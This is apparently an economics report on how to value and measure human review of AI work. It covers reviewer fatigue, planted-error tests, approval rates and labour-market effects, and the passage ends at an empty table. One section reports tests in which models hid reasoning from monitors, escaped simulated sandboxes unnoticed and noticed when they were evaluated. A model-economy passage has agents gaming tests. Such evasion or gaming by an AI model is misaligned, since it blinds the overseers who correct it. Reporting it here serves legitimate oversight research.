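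Let the set-up time be 0.5, and let every request follow a failure, so that every case has an error to correct. The number of useful corrections per unit of time is then

(1 − *e*^(−*t*)) / (*t* + 0.5).

| Time spent on each review | Errors corrected | Cases handled per unit of time | Useful corrections per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 0.86 | 58% | 0.74 | 0.42 |
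| 1.5 | 78% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Reviewers who hurry waste set-up time on cases they then fail to correct, while those who linger could correct more errors by moving on. A reviewer corrects the most errors in a given time when a little more time on the present case would correct as many errors as the same time spent on new cases. This happens when *e*^*t* = *t* + 1.5, which gives *t* ≈ 0.86. At that pace the reviewer misses 42% of the errors, so the employer would want slower reviews if a missed error could do serious damage.

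Each review should be longer when set-up takes longer. The best review time is about 1.5 with a set-up time of 2, and about 0.42 with a set-up time of 0.1. A clearer display of the case would therefore save reading time and let the reviewer give up sooner on difficult cases.

The last column of the table multiplies the wage formula's two parts, speed and accuracy, which must be measured at the same pace of work. Suppose an employer measures speed on a busy afternoon, when reviewers spend 0.25 units of time on each case, but measures accuracy in a careful trial, when they spend 3 units. The estimate would be 1.33 × 0.95 = 1.27 corrections per unit of time, three times the most that reviewers can achieve at any pace.

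Rewards also affect the pace. In Qi and Wang's model, the worker earns the same reward for every successful project, including those the AI completes correctly without help. With a set-up time of 0.5, the worker earns the most by no longer checking once the AI succeeds a third of the time, because starting new projects brings in more than correcting old ones. So an employer who paid for each finished case could record a very high capacity while getting almost no review.

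In Qi and Wang's main result, workers who overrate the AI cut their checking too far, and over some range a larger AI then reduces the number of projects that succeed. The exponential curve is an assumption, so 0.86 is an illustration, not a target for real reviewers. An employer would have to estimate the curve by giving similar cases to reviewers under different time limits. Timing reviewers again after a new model arrives would also be wise, since they may trust it more and read less.

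### Capacity that runs out during a shift

An hourly rate may also not show that a person can judge only so many requests well before tiring. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. An automatic guard scores each action for risk, lets the low-scoring ones go ahead and sends the rest to the reviewer. Turan used 125 actions, most chosen to be hard to judge, and labeled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or a block.

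The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 50% chance at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onward. Turan then varied the share of actions that the guard sent to the reviewer and counted the dangerous ones that got past both.

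| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The guard lets dangerous actions through if it sends the reviewer too few actions, but sending too many wears the reviewer out by the time the dangerous ones arrive. For all three reviewer capacities, sending every action was worse than leaving some to the guard.

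Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, and points out that the result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes while fresh and never recovers by taking a break. The numbers of missed actions are also large partly because the guard was weak on these hard cases. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how many actions a real company should send to its reviewers.

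It does show a gap in the wage formula, though. The request rate cancelled out only because review quality stayed the same. If every review tires the reviewer, the chance that a review helps also depends on how many requests the reviewer has already handled that shift. An employer can check for this by comparing accuracy early and late in the shift.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. The employer would track the age of waiting requests, each reviewer's approvals per hour, how long they spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Tracking these figures together makes it harder to mistake careless approval for high capacity.

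### A backlog of software flaws

In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, AI models found possible security flaws much faster than people could review them. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. By 2 November, its dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) had given the totals on 8 October as more than 29,000 found and about 6,000 reviewed, and described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". In less than four weeks, the number found had grown by almost 9,000 and the number reviewed by a few hundred. No average wait exists under these conditions, because the backlog keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* states that proper review is possible only if the number of outputs times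 the review time for each does not exceed the reviewers' total time. At the October pace, the firms would need years to work through the existing list, even if Claude found nothing more.

By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects. It had sent 3,225 of those reports without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them, which left the checking to the maintainers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Glasswing. Of the 34 that Stenberg had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed flaws of low severity. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that Stenberg's team had spent hours in May checking five supposedly confirmed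 findings and found one flaw of low severity.

Someone also has to write and release a fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the public records of 8 September and 2 November and finds that findings rose by 11,813, while flaws marked as fixed rose by only 15, to 217. Anthropic, which counts fixes differently, lists 629 patched flaws on its dashboard. Cornelißen explains that this figure includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, and notes that VulnCheck itself sells vulnerability data. The larger figure is probably the better measure of what maintainers have achieved, but it is still only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic cautions that patches take a long time to create.

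An estimate of review capacity therefore has to account for more than the time the security firms spend on each flaw. If the maintainers are already working as fast as they can, a firm that doubled its reviews would lengthen the maintainers' backlog without getting more flaws fixed.

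## Measuring the chance that a review helps

Employers can measure one of the two numbers in the wage formula by timing reviewers. The other, the chance that a review helps once a machine has sent a request, is harder to measure because an employer who sees how a reviewed case turned out doesn't see how it would have turned out without the review.

Counting only the cases that machines send to reviewers can substantially change the measured chance that a review helps. In the health care example, the person working alone can treat 30% of all patients, but only 24% of those whom the machines fail to treat (10 of 42 an hour), because the machines have already treated some of the easier ones. Even a perfect test of reviewers on ordinary cases would therefore give the wrong number.

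### Four steps to a useful review

For a review to help, something must be wrong with the machine's work, the reviewer must notice it, the reviewer must be able to fix it, and the fix must arrive in time. The chance of all four is the product of four probabilities:

P(help | request) = P(wrong | request) × P(notice | wrong) × P(can fix | noticed) × P(in time | can fix).

Suppose a company has a reviewer approve 1,000 actions that a coding agent wants to take, and 200 of them are wrong. The reviewer notices 60% of the wrong ones, which is 120, and knows how to fix 75% of those, which is 90. Nine in ten fixes arrive in time, so the reviewer rescues 81 actions:

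0.2 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.081.

The other 800 actions were fine, but the reviewer may wrongly override some of them. A reviewer who does this to 2% of them loses 16 successes, leaving a net gain of 65, or 6.5% of requests. At the 7.5 requests an hour from the previous section, the reviewer adds about half a successful task an hour.

A more suspicious reviewer would catch more errors but could be worth less. If the share of errors noticed rises from 60% to 80%, the reviewer corrects 108 actions instead of 81. But if the share of good actions wrongly overridden also rises, from 2% to 6%, the reviewer ruins 48 instead of 16, and the net gain falls from 65 actions to 60.

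When requests come only after the machine has detected a failure, the first two probabilities are both 1. The reviewer knows from the request that something is wrong, so only the reviewer's ability to fix it and the timing remain to be measured. Ide and Talamàs model this case, which is by far the easiest to measure.

Each probability applies only to the cases that passed the step before, so an employer can't measure the four in separate trials and multiply the averages. Suppose half of all errors are obvious, and the reviewer notices and can fix every one. The other half are subtle. The reviewer notices 20% of those and could fix 50% if someone pointed them out. Across all errors, the reviewer notices 60% and could fix 75%, which multiply to 45%. But the reviewer actually notices and can fix 55%, because the errors that are easier to notice are also easier to fix.

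### What reviewers need in order to intervene

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory whose researchers test how well AI agents do ordinary lab work. They write that a person can intervene in time only if they know enough about what the system can and can't do, can observe what it is doing, and have real control over it. Roughly, knowledge and observation determine whether a reviewer notices an error, and control determines whether they can fix it. Passi and Singh found that the companies building agents mostly provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and do less to help people understand what the agent has done.

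In one of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to use video of fruit flies reacting to a light to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and off, and then average across the flies. Its results fell within the accepted range, and the researchers at first counted the task as a success. When they checked the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong," since that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

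If the employer needs only the number, the review found nothing to fix. But if the method also has to work on the next batch of flies, the review found a failure that checking the output would have missed. The employer has to decide which it needs before counting anything, because the choice changes both probabilities.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher could check the analysis in seconds by looking at a plot. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so if the lines for the two legs don't alternate, something in the analysis is wrong. But this check misses some errors. Scientists often use Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. An agent that carelessly moves data between these programming languages can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still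 look reasonable.

Noticing more errors also takes longer. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need slightly over half an hour just to read them. An employer could raise the chance of noticing an error by requiring reviewers to read every message, but each reviewer's capacity would fall to fewer than two such requests an hour.

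### An estimate from two success rates

An employer who can't measure the four steps may still know how often the machines succeed with and without people. In the July 2026 revision of *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs show that these two rates are enough in their basic model. If *Y*(AI) is the success rate of the AI alone and *Y*(human + AI) is the success rate with reviewers, then

chance a review helps = [*Y*(human + AI) − *Y*(AI)] / [1 − *Y*(AI)].

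This is the fraction from the wage derivation, with measured success rates in place of the model's probabilities. Researchers call its numerator the performance gap.

Many studies report only the gap, which can move in the opposite direction from the chance that a review helps, for example when a company replaces its machines with better ones.

| | Success of AI alone | Success with reviewers | Gap | Failures of AI alone | Chance a review helps |
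|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machines | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 60% | 33% |
| New machines | 70% | 82% | 12 points | 30% | 40% |

Out of every 100 tasks, reviewers now rescue 12 instead of 20, but they handle 30 requests instead of 60. The chance that a review helps has therefore risen from 33% to 40%, which makes an hour of review worth 20% more. An employer who looked only at the gap would think the hour had lost 40% of its value. The chance can also fall. It would be only 20% if the new machines succeeded on 76% of tasks with reviewers instead of 82%. Whether it rises or falls depends on the kind of failures that the better machines eliminate, which is discussed in the section on forecasting pay.

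The formula applies when the AI tries every task first and passes on exactly the tasks it fails. If a person instead works on every task alongside the AI, Ide and Talamàs show that the value of the person's time is the gap itself. For any rule in between, the chance that a review helps is the gap divided by the request rate. If the new machines also sent half of their successes for review, they would send requests on 65% of tasks, and the chance that a review helps would be 12/65, or 18%.

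The estimate is imprecise when the AI is very reliable. Suppose an AI succeeds on 98% of 1,000 tasks alone and on 99% of another 1,000 with reviewers. The formula gives a 50% chance that a review helps. But with samples of that size, sampling error could easily move the gap between the success rates by a percentage point either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 100%. Tracking the outcome of each review request is more informative. The second group of tasks would produce about 20 requests, and if reviewers rescued 10 of them, the plausible range would be roughly 30% to 70%, which is still wide but takes half as many tasks to obtain.

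### Experiments that compare people and AI

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested how the quality of an AI model affects the work of people who use it. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. Merali randomly assigned them to one of 13 language models or to a group without AI. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 per task, and another $15 if experienced professionals graded the work at 5 or more out of 7. Merali also had the models do some of the tasks alone and had their answers graded the same way.

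People finished faster with newer models, by about 8% for each year of progress. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI received an average grade of 3.52, and people with AI averaged 4.34. Models working alone scored about half a point higher for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged more than 6. But the average for people with AI stayed near 4.35 whichever model they used. They improved the work of the weak models, which scored between about 3.3 and 3.7 alone, and made the work of the strongest models worse.

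Merali concludes that people can improve a model's work only when it is slightly better than their own. The pay may also have contributed to this result, since participants earned no more for a grade of 7 than for a grade of 5. They used a plain chat window with few tools, so the results may not apply to the agents companies use now.

The participants in this experiment worked on whole tasks from the beginning, including those the model would have done well without them, so the results don't show that reviewers of the best models have negative value. Suppose a strong model gives 90 good answers out of 100. People who work on all 100 spoil 20 of the good answers and repair 5 of the 10 bad ones, leaving 75 good answers and a gap of minus 15 points. If the same people had received only the 10 bad answers, they would have repaired half of them. Merali didn't measure this repair rate, which is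 the relevant one for a reviewer who handles failures, and an average grade doesn't show how many of a model's answers were failures.

Ide and Talamàs list Merali's experiment and a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone among the studies that compare people working with AI to AI working alone on the same problems. A meta-analysis combines the results of earlier studies, which gives a more precise average, but it can't measure how well people do on the problems where the AI fails unless the original studies separated those problems. Any study available in 2024 also used models that are now well out of date.

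### Measuring help on the requests themselves

The most direct method is to withhold review at random. The employer sends a random half of incoming requests to reviewers and lets the machine go ahead without an answer on the rest. Because the split is random, the two halves are alike on average, and the difference in their success rates is the net help from review, with the harm from wrong overrides already subtracted.

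In the example with 1,000 actions, 80% of the unreviewed half and 86.5% of the reviewed half would succeed, a difference of 6.5 percentage points. The margin of error would be about plus or minus 4.6 points, so the employer would learn that review helps, but not precisely how much. Halving the margin would take four times as many actions.

A variation reduces the margin of error to about two points using the same 1,000 requests. The reviewer checks all of them and objects to 136, of which 120 are wrong and 16 are fine. The employer can then choose at random which of the 136 objections take effect. Approvals don't need to be randomized because they change nothing.

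The drawback is that the machine carries out some actions that a person has just called wrong. An employer could accept this for low-stakes, reversible work, or run the disputed actions in an isolated copy of the system, but nobody should do it with a taxi carrying a passenger. Withholding review is also worth trying when requests follow detected failures, because the machine might succeed on a second attempt or a customer might solve the problem without help. In those cases, the reviewer would have been getting credit for successes that didn't need a review.

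Planting known errors measures whether reviewers notice them, without letting anything harmful through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this kind. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask the user's permission before it acts. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use it in a practice environment. At some point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Turan's simulation had assumed such a decline, but testers with long sessions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

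Anthropic ran the same commands through an automatic check, which blocked 937 of them. The testers caught 6 of the 116 that it missed. So a person reviewing only the commands that passed the check would have stopped about 5% of the dangerous ones, compared with the 13.6% of all dangerous commands that the testers caught. An employer who measured reviewers before installing such a check, and kept using the old figure afterward, would overestimate their help more than twofold.

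The company published the test when it announced that the automatic check would replace permission requests by default for most users, so it was making a case for its own product. The testers also weren't risking their own code. Simon Willison, a software developer who comments on AI tools, accepts that constant requests for approval don't make people behave safely, but points out that the automatic check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

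A test with planted errors measures only the second of the four probabilities. To find out how often reviewers override good work, the employer also has to plant cases known to be fine. The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones. They also shouldn't be much more frequent than real ones, because people look more carefully when they expect to find something. A later section covers how pay affects reviewers' attention to rare errors.

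The third method is to keep a record of every decision and check later how the case turned out. The record should include what the machine proposed, what the reviewer saw, what they decided and when. Overrides are easy to find in the record, but many errors that the reviewer approved never come to light. To find them, the employer can have an expert recheck a random sample of approvals without telling the expert what the first reviewer decided. In the example, the reviewer approves 864 actions, 80 of which are wrong. A recheck of 100 approvals would find about nine errors, from which the employer could estimate that reviewers notice about 60% of errors. The expert should also recheck a sample of overrides to see how many were mistaken.

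Comparisons can mislead when users aren't randomly assigned to a method of review. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved each action and in 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. But users chose the method themselves. If they prefer to approve actions when a job is risky, those sessions will contain more harm even if their approvals do some good.

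### Approval and interruption rates

Companies already have plenty of data on how often people approve an agent's actions. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a job. The company suspects that many users approve single actions by reflex.

Several quite different situations would produce the approval rate in the first figure, so it doesn't establish that review helps 3% of the time. The table below shows four such situations for 1,000 requests, of which the user refuses 30.

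| Requests with something wrong | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals | Errors approved | Net help, if every correct refusal leads to a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 | 3% |
| 200 | 15 | 15 | 185 | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | −3% |

If a reviewer can help only by refusing, the approval rate limits the chance that a review helps to at most 3% in this case, the share of requests refused. The actual figure could be much lower. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did. Then only about one refusal in 22 stops a dangerous command. Users may have had good reasons for the rest, such as a command that was harmless but useless, but the log doesn't record them.

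Plans have a higher limit, 39%, and people probably read them more carefully. But a user may also reject a plan because they changed their mind or want to see another option, and the agent hasn't failed in either case.

Interruptions raise similar problems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts how often users stop Claude Code while it is working. New users did so in 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users stepping in when they see something going wrong instead of checking each action.

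If that is right, people may still be supervising even as approvals fall, and more interruptions don't necessarily mean that they are rescuing more work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups. At most perhaps a third resemble the help in the wage formula, and the figures don't show how many of those led to a success.

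### Models that are harder to check

These measurements also go out of date as AI systems change. Companies typically have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that tests advanced models before release. When the monitor finds something worrying, it can block the action or, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes, call for human review. In such cases, the monitor largely determines which requests a person receives.

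Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in their technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than their institute had expected. A news report by 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

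A reviewer who relies on that text to understand what a model did will therefore have less information. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and a team at OpenAI (2026) expect the trend to continue as models become more capable. In terms of the four steps, the chance of noticing an error falls even if the reviewer is as skilled and careful as before.

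The institute also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. One model was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps, and the institute still considers monitoring useful.

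No human reviewer took part in that test, so it doesn't measure the chance that a person would help. It shows how an employer's figures could look good while oversight gets worse. When a monitor misses a harmful action, it sends no request, so the action is left out of the calculation. Reviewers might keep helping with the same share of the requests they receive while more failures never reach them. To find this out, the employer would also have to check a random sample of the work that the monitor let through.

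Trials can also mislead because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after learning they were being monitored. A new model's error rate could therefore be lower in an obvious trial than in real work. Random checks during normal operation are less likely to have this problem, and employers should repeat them whenever the model changes.

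## Putting money on a useful review and finding who receives it

Ide and Talamàs count every success as one unit, so their wages come out in completed tasks. An employer who budgets in dollars needs one more number, *v*, which is the money the firm gains when a review turns a failure into a success. The most the firm can pay for an hour of review is then

review capacity × chance a review helps × *v*.

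### The value of a rescued task

If a completed task brings in $20 and a failed one brings in nothing, *v* is $20. If each failure also costs the firm $5 in refunds, *v* is $25, because a reviewer who prevents a failure earns the firm $20 and saves it $5.

The reviewer in the earlier example checks 1,000 actions by a coding agent, corrects 81 wrong ones and mistakenly overrides 16 correct ones. If each wrong action that gets through takes $100 of staff time to find and repair, and each mistaken override costs $20 because the agent has to redo the work, the reviewer saves the firm 81 × $100 − 16 × $20 = $7,780, or $7.78 per action reviewed. At six reviews an hour, which keeps this reviewer busy 80% of the time, an hour of review is worth $46.68. That amount has to cover the whole cost of employing the reviewer, so if payroll taxes, equipment and supervision add a quarter to the wage, the firm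 can pay at most about $37 an hour.

Rare, large losses can greatly change this figure. Suppose one of the 81 rescues stops the agent from deleting a customer database, which would have cost $50,000 instead of $100. An hour of review is then worth about $346. An employer who calculated *v* from an ordinary month would miss this, but adding $50,000 for each possible disaster would overstate the value of review, because reviewers don't catch them all. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test, a $50,000 disaster that threatens once in 1,000 requests adds $6.80 to the value of reviewing a request, not $50.

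The formula assumes that machines without a reviewer are still worth running, which may not be true if failures do damage. In the health care example, suppose a success brings in $20 and a failure costs $10. A machine working alone succeeds 16% of the time, so it loses $5.20 an hour on average and its owner would switch it off. With a reviewer it makes $4.40 an hour. One reviewer serves 2.38 machines and is therefore worth $10.48 an hour, because the rent on idle machines is zero. Setting *v* at $30 would have given $22.86, which is too high because it includes savings on damage that firms would have avoided anyway by switching the machines off.

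### Losses that fall on other people

A firm counts only its own losses when it works out *v*. Suppose that each wrong action costs the firm $100 and its customers another $400. A reviewer who prevents 0.39 wrong actions an hour saves the firm and its customers $195 in total, but only $39 of that goes to the firm. If the reviewer could earn $78 an hour as a programmer, the firm won't hire them, even though an hour of review would save $195 and cost $78.

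Liability can close this gap by making the firm pay a share *s* of its customers' losses, which raises *v* to $100 + *s* × $400. In this example, the firm would hire the reviewer once it had to pay a quarter of those losses, since *v* would then be $200 and an hour of review would be worth $78.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this reasoning to a firm that decides how much to spend on checking its AI agents. The firm spends more when it runs more agents and when it has to pay for more of the harm they do. If it pays for none of that harm, it spends as little as it can. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking benefits others by producing tools, legal precedents and knowledge about failures. Even a firm that paid for all the harm its agents did would have no reason to count those benefits.

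Some harm is also hard to trace to any one firm. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the greater the chance of an event that destroys part of everyone's output. Each firm treats that chance as fixed because its own agents barely affect it.

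In Pinter's model, more checking doesn't necessarily make people better off. When all firms check more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert. A small shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can still help if all firms make it together. Pinter, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, asked AI models for plausible parameter values and found that the common risk currently adds little to diversion. Those values are guesses, so the result is weak evidence of how much unpriced harm there is.

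### When the law requires a reviewer

A legal duty to keep a person involved can create demand for reviewers even if they rarely help. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other systems, the article doesn't specify how many cases a person must check.

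The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An employer should check which date now applies to its system.

Suppose a law requires a person to approve each decision by a bank's lending software. The reviewer approves 20 applications an hour, and each brings the bank $5. One review in 200 corrects a mistake worth $100, so the corrections are worth $10 an hour. But the bank couldn't use the software without a reviewer. If the software costs $10 an hour to rent and the bank has no other way of handling the applications, it could pay the reviewer up to $100 + $10 − $10 = $100 an hour.

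It would pay that much only if few people qualified. If the law lets any trained employee do the job, and those employees earn $25 an hour elsewhere, the bank needs to pay only about $25. How much a legal duty raises pay depends largely on who the law allows to review.

The bank also has a reason to hurry its reviewers. If each reviewer spent one minute per application instead of three, they would bring in $300 an hour instead of $100, and the bank would lose little useful help, if any. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late or has no authority to stop the work. Unless regulators can detect such reviews, requiring firms to have a reviewer won't make them pay for a good one.

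Buyers of review may have the same problem. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) describes a market in which AI systems can produce statements that look just like the results of real checks, so both sell for the same price. If a careful review costs $5 to produce and an empty certificate costs 50 cents, buyers who can't tell them apart won't pay $5 for either. Careful reviewers then have to cut corners or leave. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in 1970.

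Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers an economy in which every task needs a person and computing power is so plentiful that it is free. All income then goes to people, and their wages converge because everyone works with the same capable AI. Garicano's example is radiology. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, according to Garicano, demand for radiologists and their pay were at all-time highs. Garicano attributes this to liability and the variation in real cases, which keep a person involved in each case. But radiologists also do a lot of useful work and take years to train, so the example doesn't show how much of their pay comes from legal requirements.

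### What happens when machines are scarce

If the law lets machines work alone and compute is abundant, reviewers receive the whole gain from working with machines. In the health care example, at $20 a task, owners receive $3.20 an hour for each machine (0.16 tasks) and reviewers earn $15.24 an hour (0.762 tasks).

This changes when there are fewer than 2.38 machines per person, the number that one reviewer can serve. Suppose 1,000 people share 2,000 machines. They can't all be reviewers, because that would take 2,381 machines. Some can instead take on patients themselves and consult a machine when stuck, which uses only 0.35 of a machine per person.

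At the old rental price of 0.16, reviewing pays 0.762 and consulting pays 0.424, so everyone would rather review. Firms therefore bid up the rental price of machines until both jobs pay the same. At a rental price of *r*, a reviewer earns 2.38 × (0.48 − *r*) and a person who consults a machine earns 0.48 − 0.35 × *r*. Both earn 0.366 when *r* is 0.326. About 812 people then review and 188 consult.

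| Machines per person | Wage | Rental price of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.35 | 0.300 | 0.514 |
| Between 0.35 and 2.38 | 0.366 | 0.326 |
| More than 2.38 | 0.762 | 0.160 |

Within the middle range, more machines mean more reviewers and fewer people consulting, but the wage stays the same. With fewer than 0.35 machines per person, some people have to work alone. They produce 0.30 tasks an hour, and nobody else can earn more than that, because firms could replace anyone paid more with someone working alone.

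The wage drops suddenly at 2.38 machines per person because the next best use of a machine changes. With 2,382 machines for 1,000 people, one machine has no reviewer. It produces 0.16 tasks an hour alone, so no owner can charge more than that. With 2,380 machines, every machine has a person working with it, and an additional machine would help someone move from consulting to reviewing. The move raises that person's output from 0.48 to 1.14 tasks an hour and takes 2.03 additional machines, so each is worth 0.326 tasks an hour. The machines are identical, so every owner can charge this price. Total output is almost the same on both sides of the boundary, but the owners' share of it doubles.

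Ide and Talamàs point out that progress can make compute scarce. Better machines fail less often, so each reviewer can serve more of them and firms want to rent more. Faster reviewing has the same effect. With 2.4 machines per person, cutting the time per request by 2% would let each reviewer serve 2.43 machines. Compute would become scarce, and the wage would fall from 0.762 to 0.367. This drop happens only if reviewers everywhere become faster. If only one reviewer speeds up, the market price of machines doesn't change and that reviewer earns more.

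Real people and machines vary, so pay would probably decline over a range of machine numbers instead of dropping at a single point. An employer can find out which side of the decline its market is on by comparing a machine's rent with what the machine earns without a reviewer. If the rent is clearly higher, machine owners are receiving part of the gain from review.

### What happens when tasks run short

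Ide and Talamàs assume there are always more tasks than people and machines can take on. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, contrasts this with a "compute glut", in which there are more machines than tasks. Some machines then stand idle, and the price of renting one falls to zero. Firms compete for tasks instead, so whoever controls the tasks, such as a company with many customers, can charge for access to them.

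In the health care example, a machine working alone treats 16% of patients, so firms will pay 0.16 for access to each patient. A reviewer who serves 2.38 machines still earns 2.38 × (0.48 − 0.16) = 0.762. The 0.16 now goes to whoever controls access to the patients rather than to the machines' owners.

The reviewer's pay is the same, but their alternatives are worse. A person working alone now has to pay 0.16 for a patient whom they have a 30% chance of treating successfully, so their income falls from 0.30 to 0.14. Anyone who succeeds less often than the machine can't cover that price. In Garicano's version, which ranks knowledge on a single scale, everyone below the AI's level becomes unemployed, while those above it still handle the cases it can't.

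This holds as long as there are enough tasks to keep every reviewer busy. If there were fewer than 2.38 patients an hour for each person in the example, some reviewers would have nothing to do. One more reviewer would then add nothing to output, and pay would fall to whatever people could earn in other work.

Garicano also asks whether firms would create new tasks. Turning a vague need into a task for an AI system costs money because someone has to specify the job, supply the data, check the result and make it safe to pay for. If this costs 0.06 per task and a machine alone earns 0.16, firms will keep creating tasks until machines are scarce relative to tasks again and rent for 0.10. If it costs 0.16 or more, they won't create any. Since checking is part of the cost, cheaper review can lead firms to create more tasks for machines, and so more work for reviewers.

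### Reviewers of unequal skill

The reviewers in these examples all know the same things. In their 2025 paper, Ide and Talamàs let people differ, but they measure knowledge on a single scale from 0 to 1, where a person's level is the share of problems they can solve alone. If the AI's level is *a*, a reviewer's level is *z* and each request takes *c* units of time, a reviewer of machines earns

*w*(*z*) = (*z* − *a*) / [*c* × (1 − *a*)].

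This applies the earlier wage formula to one person at a time. The machine fails on a share 1 − *a* of problems, and the reviewer can solve *z* − *a* of them.

In Ide and Talamàs's example, the AI is at level 0.425 and *c* is 0.5. A reviewer at level 0.8 earns 1.30 and one at 0.9 earns 1.65. The second reviewer can solve an eighth more problems but earns over a quarter more, because the machines have already dealt with the problems that both reviewers can solve. An employer who paid all reviewers the same would therefore tend to lose the best ones.

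A person working alone earns *z*. Reviewing machines pays less than that for anyone below

*z* = *a* / [1 − *c* × (1 − *a*)],

which is 0.596 here. A person at level 0.5 knows more than the AI but can help with only 13% of its failures, and would earn 0.26 as a reviewer compared with 0.50 alone.

In the full model, people start reviewing machines only at a higher level, about 0.70, because those slightly below it earn more by helping less knowledgeable people. The table below compares wages before and after the AI arrives, assuming people are spread evenly across the scale.

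| Person's level | Wage before AI | Work after AI | Wage after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
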